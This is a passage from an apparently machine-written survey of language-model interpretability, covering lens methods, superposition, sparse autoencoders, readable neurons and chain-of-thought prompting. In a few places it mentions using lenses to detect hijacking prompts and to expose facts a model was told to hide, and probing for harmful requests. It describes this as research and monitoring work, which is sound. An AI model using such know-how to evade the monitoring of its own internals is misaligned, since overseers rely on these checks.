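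Mor Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined neurons from all 16 layers of a language model. For each neuron, they collected the texts that activated it most and asked people to look for patterns. The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6. In lower layers, the texts often shared their last word, while in upper layers they more often shared a topic. Geva and colleagues then checked whether the word a neuron promoted most was the one that followed its top text. It almost never was in the first ten layers. In the layers above, the rate reached only about 3.5 per cent, though this was still far above chance. Researchers disagree about whether such neurons have a single readable meaning.

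### The logit lens

In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied a model's output layer to the stream before the model had finished. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the table of output vectors, the logit lens is

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. In the example above, the running total after the first layer is 0.0, so the lens would show the model undecided between "are" and "is". As *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, the lens gives the model's prediction on the assumption that later layers add nothing.

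In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the middle layers often held a plausible guess at the next word and later layers refined it, consistent with the idea of successive refinement. Researchers could watch a prediction develop without training a probe or choosing in advance what to look for.

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers use the same directions as the output layer, but nothing in the design guarantees this, because later layers can convert one set of directions into another. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Nora Belrose and colleagues, 2023) reported that in some models, including BLOOM, the logit lens often just returned the input word in more than half the layers. When the lens gives an unreadable result, the layer may still hold information that the lens isn't suited to read.

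### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues added a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts only the matrix $A_\ell$ and the list $b_\ell$, leaving the model unchanged, so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones. The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens did. Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of predictions across layers to recognise prompts containing instructions meant to hijack the model. *What do your logits know?* notes that both lenses have exposed facts that a model had been instructed not to reveal.

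But a lens that predicts the final answer well can hide the steps that lead to it. Suppose the model is asked indirectly for the colour of Mars. A state that contains "Mars" usually leads to "red", so the tuned lens learns to output "red" whether or not the model has worked that out yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the lenses on a question of this kind, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Depth here is the percentage of the way through the model.

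| Lens | What it read as depth increased |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Meaningless fragments below 58%, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% onwards |
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

They also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. At those depths, the tuned lens was mostly predicting common words.

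### The Jacobian lens

The third lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, measures what would happen if the stream changed slightly. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry shows how much one number in the final state changes when one number at layer $\ell$ rises a little. Backpropagation can calculate it, much as it calculates the saliency map of an image. A single prompt's Jacobian depends heavily on that prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts, over every position $t$, and over the effects on that position and all later ones, $t'$:

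$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens.

Suppose a toy stream has two numbers, the output vector for "river" is (1, 0), the one for "spider" is (0, 1), and a middle layer holds (2, 1). The logit lens scores "river" at 2 and "spider" at 1. Now suppose that, on average, raising the first number by 1 changes the final state by (0.2, 0.9), and raising the second by 1 changes it by (0.1, 0.8). Then $J_\ell h_\ell$ is 2 × (0.2, 0.9) + 1 × (0.1, 0.8) = (0.5, 2.6), which scores "river" at 0.5 and "spider" at 2.6.

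If the activations were normally distributed, then by Stein's lemma the average Jacobian would equal the matrix that best predicts the final state by least squares. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this relation to explain why the lens works and to describe the errors that arise when the assumption fails. The Jacobian and tuned lenses presumably differ so much because real activations aren't normally distributed, and because the tuned lens is trained on the next word alone.

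The new lens revealed intermediate steps that never appeared in the model's output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's middle layers contained "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else in the stream, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order.

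The spider swap might have worked only because the "spider" direction already partly encoded the answer, "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which is good evidence that the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also found limits to what the lens can show. In one test, they swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during both tasks, but the model relied on that direction only to name the author. The researchers compare the directions the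 lens finds to a "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes some information available for speech and reasoning. These directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the stream, so the lens misses most of what the model computes.

It can also only name concepts that are single tokens, and it returns a list of words without showing how they relate. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't establish that the model has connected them, which is the binding problem that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986.

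### Clearer readings from the early layers

In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens mostly returned noise. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether those layers held nothing that words could express or whether the lens missed what was there. Later work suggests that the lens at least partly caused the noise. A variant called the R-lens changes the backward pass so that fewer errors build up on the way to the early layers. For a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the original lens didn't show it until layer 14.

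Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, went further in October with the J++ lens. Some positions in a text produce very noisy derivatives, which spoil an average that counts all positions equally. They therefore grouped similar activations into clusters and calculated a separate Jacobian $J_{\ell,c}$ for each cluster $c$. Learned weights $\lambda_c$ then combine these into one matrix per layer:

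$$J_\ell^{++}=\sum_c \lambda_c\,J_{\ell,c}$$

The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The method also includes the R-lens's change and filters out words that tend to appear for no good reason. In tests by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, who describe the work as preliminary, it found hidden intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Selecting for good readings carries a risk, because a clean list of words is weaker evidence about the model if the method has learned to favour clean lists.

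### Four streams instead of one

All three lenses assume a single stream, but some recent models have several. Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, keep $n$ parallel copies of the stream. Each attention or feedforward layer $F$ reads a weighted mixture of them and writes its output back to each in different amounts. The streams also mix with one another:

$$X_{\ell+1}=H^{\text{res}}_\ell X_\ell+(H^{\text{post}}_\ell)^{T}F(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell)$$

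The rows of $X$ are the streams. $H^{\text{pre}}$ holds the reading weights, $H^{\text{post}}$ the writing weights, and $H^{\text{res}}$ the mixing weights. The model adjusts all three for every token. Unrestricted mixing can make training unstable. If each mixing step enlarged the signal by 10 per cent, 86 steps would enlarge it about 3,600 times. *mHC* (2025) prevents this by requiring the mixing weights to be zero or positive and every row and column of $H^{\text{res}}$ to add up to 1. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes a family of large open-weight models that use this design.

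Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, warn that most interpretability methods don't carry over directly. Researchers can still measure each layer's direct contribution, because the weights are known for any one text and each layer's output enters the final sum multiplied by a number they can calculate. If the model simply adds its streams together at the end, the mixing cancels out because each column of $H^{\text{res}}$ adds up to 1, and the multiplier is the sum of that layer's writing weights.

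The logit lens is harder to apply here because there are now several states to decode. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies it to each stream separately and adds ablations, since streams that look alike may not affect the output equally. Peng and colleagues had shown this in a model with 781 million parameters by zeroing two similar streams and then restoring one. Restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the change in the model's output, compared with 67 per cent for stream 1.

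*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams. A typical attention or feedforward layer effectively used about two streams, but the dominant stream changed with depth, so a researcher who followed only one would miss much of the computation. Zhao, Li and colleagues then altered the mixing weights and recorded the rise in perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are.

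| Change to the mixing weights | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| No mixing in the second half of the model | 1.9% |
| No mixing in the first half | 41% |
| First half fixed at each layer's average weights | 0.2% |

The last row is encouraging for interpretability because fixed mixing weights do nearly as well on this measure as the ones the model adjusts for every token. Researchers may therefore be able to treat the mixing as a constant part of the network. The R-lens already works on this model, with the mixing weights held constant during the backward pass.

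### Attention over earlier layers

Attention Residuals, which the Kimi Team introduced in 2026, replace the running sum altogether. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $\ell$ as

$$a_\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{\ell,i}\,v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the token's vector, each later $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and softmax makes the weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ add up to 1. In an ordinary transformer, every weight would be 1. A cheaper version groups layers into blocks, adds up the outputs within each block and applies attention to the totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model with 80 billion parameters that uses this version, with four transformer layers per block.

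Giving each layer its own weighted sum of earlier outputs undermines the logit lens more than extra streams do. The input to layer 20 is no longer an unfinished version of the final state, because layer 21 can put little weight on the outputs that layer 20 weighted heavily and draw on the output of layer 3 instead. Changing the input to one layer also no longer changes everything that later layers receive, so a patching experiment may miss information that reaches them by another route. If the output layer uses the same kind of weighted sum, a researcher can still measure each layer's direct contribution by multiplying its output by its weight in that final sum.

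The weights also form a table showing how much weight each layer gives every earlier one. An ordinary transformer has no such table, because its layers all receive the same running sum and select from it through their own weights. But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, a weakness the table shares with attention maps between words.

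## More concepts than neurons: superposition, sparse autoencoders and the return to single neurons (1996 to 2026)

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position in a text. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, but the model can recognise far more people, places and phrases. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Zoom In* used the word "superposition" for a single circuit in an image network, an example that Cammarata has since rejected. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in a network small enough to understand completely.

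### Five features in two dimensions

The network receives five features $x$, compresses them into two numbers $h$, and tries to recover the original five:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. As *Alternative models of superposition* points out, the model has only 15 adjustable numbers. Each artificial feature is zero some or most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

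If the features are nearly always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and does not store the other three. As the features become rarer, it stores more of them. When each is active about a tenth of the time, the five directions form a regular pentagon.

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart. If every direction has length 1, a feature with a value of 1 adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.81 to the reading of each of the other two. This unwanted effect is called interference.

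| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 active, before the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Feature 1 active, after the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| The same with a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 active, after the ReLU, no bias | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference. A negative bias can remove the rest, but it also lowers the correct reading. Without a bias, the squared error in the second row is 2 × 0.31² = 0.19. A network that stored only two of the five features would have a squared error of 0 on those two and 1 on each of the other three, which averages 0.6 across the five. So the pentagon is better when features occur one at a time.

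It works badly when several features occur together. In the last row, features 1 and 3 nearly cancel each other, and the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. If all five are active at full strength, their directions add up to zero, so the network retains nothing.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two easily confused concepts. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents "red" as (0.7, 0.7) and "circle" as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the layer has only two features in two dimensions and their directions are at right angles. Finding a polysemantic neuron, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did in NETtalk, is therefore not enough to establish the superposition hypothesis.

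A direction can also represent a single training example rather than a general feature. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on very small sets of examples and found that the networks stored individual examples in superposition.

The toy model shows that superposition can occur in a neural network, but not how much of it occurs in a large language model, whose features nobody knows in advance.

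### A network built to be readable

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, researchers can try to prevent it during training or undo it afterwards. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried prevention. They changed the function that feedforward neurons apply to their total inputs, so that neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

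Total inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron is almost unaffected. Inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a feature spread over four neurons loses three-quarters of its strength. This encourages the network to give each feature a neuron of its own.

In blind tests, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 60 per cent of the neurons, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary transformers. The gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, the change made a model perform like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a step that rescales the layer's activations restored the lost performance, but probably also brought back some superposition, because rescaling can enlarge a weak pattern that SoLU has suppressed. Elhage and colleagues suspected that they had made some features easier to read by hiding others.

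### A sparse code for photographs

The method for undoing superposition comes from research on vision. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996), in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*, wanted to know why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. They described each small patch of a photograph, $I$, as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$ from a learned list, and looked for the patterns and weights that minimise

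$$\Big\lVert I-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the error in the reconstructed patch. The second is a penalty for using many patterns at once, such as $S(a)=|a|$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The learned patterns were short edges and stripes at different angles, much like those the cells respond to most strongly. Edges emerged without being specified in the formula because a photograph contains few of them at any one place, so a few such patterns are enough to describe each patch.

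The list can be longer than the number of pixels in the patch, so the method suits superposition. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) applied it to word vectors in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They described every vector as a sum of at most five directions from a list of about 2,000. The vector for "tie" separated into directions for clothing, sports results and electrical wiring, among others. This partly solved a problem Bengio and colleagues had noticed in 2003, that an ambiguous word has only one vector.

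### How a sparse autoencoder works

Olshausen and Field had to search for the best weights separately for each patch. A sparse autoencoder learns to calculate them in one step. If $h$ is a list of activations from the model under study, then

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. Researchers usually keep these columns at length 1, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

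1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the activations at one point in it.
2. Choose the number of features, usually several times the number of activations.
3. Train the autoencoder to minimise $L$, leaving the model unchanged.
4. Collect the passages that activate each feature most, and give it a label.
5. Raise or lower the feature inside the model, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

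The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. Feature 1 alone gives $h = (1, 0)$. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions could reconstruct $h$ perfectly using either feature 1 at a strength of 1, which is correct, or features 2 and 5 at 1.62 each. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so training favours the first.

As a side effect, the penalty trains the autoencoder to understate every feature. Lowering feature 1 to 0.95, for example, gives a slightly smaller total, 0.05² + 0.095 = 0.0975. Later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

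The problem is harder when features 1 and 3 are active together. Then $h$ is (0.19, 0.59), which is exactly 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The autoencoder would activate only feature 2, because it is penalized less for using one feature than two. Such coincidences should be much rarer in thousands of dimensions, but the method always depends on the assumption that the explanation with the fewest and weakest features is right.

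### From 512 neurons to millions of features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with 512 feedforward neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one of these neurons as active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder split the layer into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew.

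One of the paper's authors rated samples of neurons and features on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. These results come from one rater and one unusually small model.

The researchers chose the number of features. When they chose a larger number, a single feature often split into several narrower ones, so there may be no correct number.

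In 2024, Templeton, Tom Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, roughly two-thirds of which were never active in their tests. Some of the others responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* notes that the features closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge concerned other things in San Francisco and California. The model claimed to be the bridge when the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum.

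Even this list was incomplete. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, drew attention to how much the autoencoders left out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting one of the best available autoencoders into a language model's residual stream made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This tended to be hard to see in papers because they reported the error on an ordinary scale. An increase in error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most computing power.

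### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs to trace how one active feature leads to another, which a list of features doesn't show. Jack Lindsey and colleagues used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

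They began by training a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It receives the input to a feedforward layer and predicts that layer's output, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. For one prompt, they then held the attention weights fixed and added a correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong. Under these conditions, the effect of one feature on the total input to a later one is a simple product:

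$$\text{contribution}=\text{strength of the earlier feature}\times\text{weight of the connection}$$

If the "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a feature that promotes "Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature. Sanger had multiplied activations by weights in the same way to analyse a small version of NETtalk. The new method has the advantage that the features it connects usually have readable labels.

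The researchers removed the weak connections and grouped similar features, which left a graph with two main routes. In one, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which promoted "Austin". In the other, "capital" and "state" activated features that promoted the name of a capital city. The graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with a learned association.

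They tested the graph by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a direct association with Dallas would not have produced the capital of California.

The method holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph can't explain why the heads attended where they did. The researchers reported that the method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

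### Random networks, random starts and a harder test

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automatic tests scored the resulting features similarly to features from trained models. The random models had learned nothing, so a high score alone can't show that a feature is something the model learned.

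One likely reason is that text is already sparse. Each position holds only one word from a large vocabulary, and a random network turns each word into its own direction among many overlapping ones. The autoencoder can recover these directions, and each can be given a neat label. Tiňo and colleagues had warned about the same problem in recurrent networks, which form meaningful clusters before training. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They say probes, saliency methods and even causal analyses can mislead in this way, and recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

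In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported a different problem. They trained autoencoders on the same activations from one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 131,000 features, but only about 30 per cent of them matched. Rosenberg and Sejnowski had also found different units in each of their three versions of NETtalk, but those were separate networks. Paulo and Belrose studied a single network, so the differences came from the autoencoders. Each autoencoder's list of features may be a reasonable description of the layer, but none is the definitive list of features the model uses.

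Then researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether the features were useful. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the new kinds of request. The team decided to make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

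The test suited ordinary probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels and can suggest features that nobody has thought of. Still, safety researchers wanted to solve the problem being tested, and probes did better on it with less compute. Other researchers continued to train autoencoders, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts them for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

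### Neurons with a gate

Researchers who returned to single neurons in 2026 were looking at a different kind of neuron. Most recent language models use a gated design called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and multiplies the results:

$$a_i=\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$$

The neuron then adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is its fixed output vector. SiLU resembles a ReLU but gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, so the gate does not fully close when its input is negative.

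| Gate, $g_i\cdot x$ | Other input, $u_i\cdot x$ | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Adds the output vector strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Subtracts it strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 | Subtracts it weakly |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Adds it weakly |

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports that the four cases can have quite different functions, and its software displays examples of each. A tool that shows only the highest activations misses three of the four. Goodfire's researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles.

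### The new case for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a computation as sparsely with feedforward neurons as with autoencoder features. They gave the question about Dallas to another model and found small groups of neurons that represent steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these neurons changed the answer. If this holds in general, researchers can trace circuits without training a second network whose features depend on its starting weights.

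In November, Tigges and colleagues made a broader case using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the feedforward layers contain many small groups of neurons, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

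This figure is somewhat favourable to the model because, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Choosing the neurons by ranking them all together lowered that share to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a small percentage rise in loss can represent a lot of training.

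inneratom-ai then tested 23 models. Larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone who wants to explain one predicted word therefore has more to read in a larger model.

Sparse activity doesn't make neurons readable either, as NETtalk's hidden units had shown. Tigges and colleagues therefore examined which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and sorted its activity into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

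They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions could predict anything:

- **Detection.** Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- **Simulation.** When the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description, they undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could repair. This covered only strong activations.
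- **Writing new text.** From the descriptions, agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is the most convincing, because a description based on an accidental similarity between examples is unlikely to produce a new record. Detection is much easier, since even a description as vague as "places in the western United States" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random text quite well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around its safety training. These are the situations in which people most need an explanation of what a model is doing.

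Cammarata gives the most quoted figures, from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 per cent had two related functions. The remaining 2 to 4 per cent were unexplained. Cammarata thinks the offshoots develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

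Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. They used the Jacobian lens to turn output vectors into words, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and in both cases it adds "John". An existing automatic description of what activates this neuron did not mention the name.

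Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found the same weakness in autoencoder features. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

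### New networks, better tools or looser criteria?

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, from a project that Cammarata had started. By the paper's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. Cammarata's figure three years later was 90 per cent, but the two figures measured different things.

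| Study | Model | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Ordinary transformers | A person quickly forms a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One layer, 512 neurons | Blind rating from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A written description predicts the activations | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% of poles |
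| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Open-weight models | Two unrelated concepts in the output at once | About 1% of cases or fewer |

The first three studies all examined older designs without gates, yet their results range from almost nothing to a third. So the choice of standard can change the result greatly even when the architectures are similar.

The standards of 2026 are also looser in some ways. They count poles instead of neurons, so a neuron with one function on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side counts as two successes. This is reasonable for a gated neuron, since the two sides have opposite effects, but a rater in 2023 might have called the whole neuron polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". The "John" neuron, for example, would qualify if judged by the meaning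 of its output but not by whether its inputs share a topic.

Better tools clearly account for some of the change. In Cammarata's audit, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until someone noticed that it often predicted the word "boat". The software missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Finding the name John in the output reveals something about the neuron, and a strict rater would have to accept it once someone pointed it out.

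The evidence about architecture is weaker. SoLU shows that changing the activation function can make many more neurons readable, and Cammarata's retrained image network supports this. But none of these studies trained two language models that differ only in whether their neurons have gates. Mixtures of experts add a complication, because the router sorts the tokens before the experts receive them. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

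Researchers could separate these causes by applying the 2026 tools to GPT-2 XL, and by showing raters a mix of real neurons from Qwen3-32B and random combinations without telling them which is which. Testing an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B would also be useful, given what happened with autoencoders. inneratom-ai has announced a study to test the 90 per cent figure. For now, better tools and different criteria seem to explain more of the change than new architectures do, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

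Labelling neurons is also only part of understanding a model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, one of the sceptics quoted by Newsroom America, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. This is compatible with Cammarata's audit, because a person could know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to explain how 286,000 of them together produce the next word.

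Readable neurons don't rule out superposition either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the feedforward neurons, where interference would add too much noise to the calculation. A feedforward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so nothing favors lining features up with its individual numbers.

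Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feedforward neurons, all of which write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for every dimension. Unless most of them write nearly the same things, the stream has to carry different outputs in overlapping directions. If neurons have separate meanings, as the 2026 studies suggest, the stream must hold far more concepts than it has dimensions, and researchers will still need a way to separate them to read it.

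## Large language models: written reasoning and activations translated into text (2022 to 2026)

By 2022, the largest language models had hundreds of billions of weights. Researchers found that a small change to the prompt (the text a user gives the model) could make these models write out intermediate steps before answering. Anyone can read those steps without a probe or a lens, but they may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

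### Steps on request

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight worked examples before each question. If an example asked how many whole eggs remain after someone buys four boxes of six and breaks five, an ordinary prompt would give only the answer, "19". Their prompt would also include the steps: "4 boxes hold 24 eggs. 24 − 5 = 19." The model continues the pattern and writes out steps for the new question. On a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, from 18 to 57 per cent without further training. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave another model no examples and added only "Let's think step by step". Its accuracy on the same problems rose from 10 to 41 per cent.

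A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it produces a token. Once it has written an intermediate result, such as "24", later positions can attend to that token, so the next calculation starts from the first layer with that result available.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain. The model did no better than with an ordinary prompt when it wrote a row of dots before answering, or when it wrote its steps after the answer, so the content of the steps evidently mattered. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, later trained small transformers to solve two artificial problems using dots in place of steps, so intermediate tokens can be useful without being readable.

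### Steps shaped by reward

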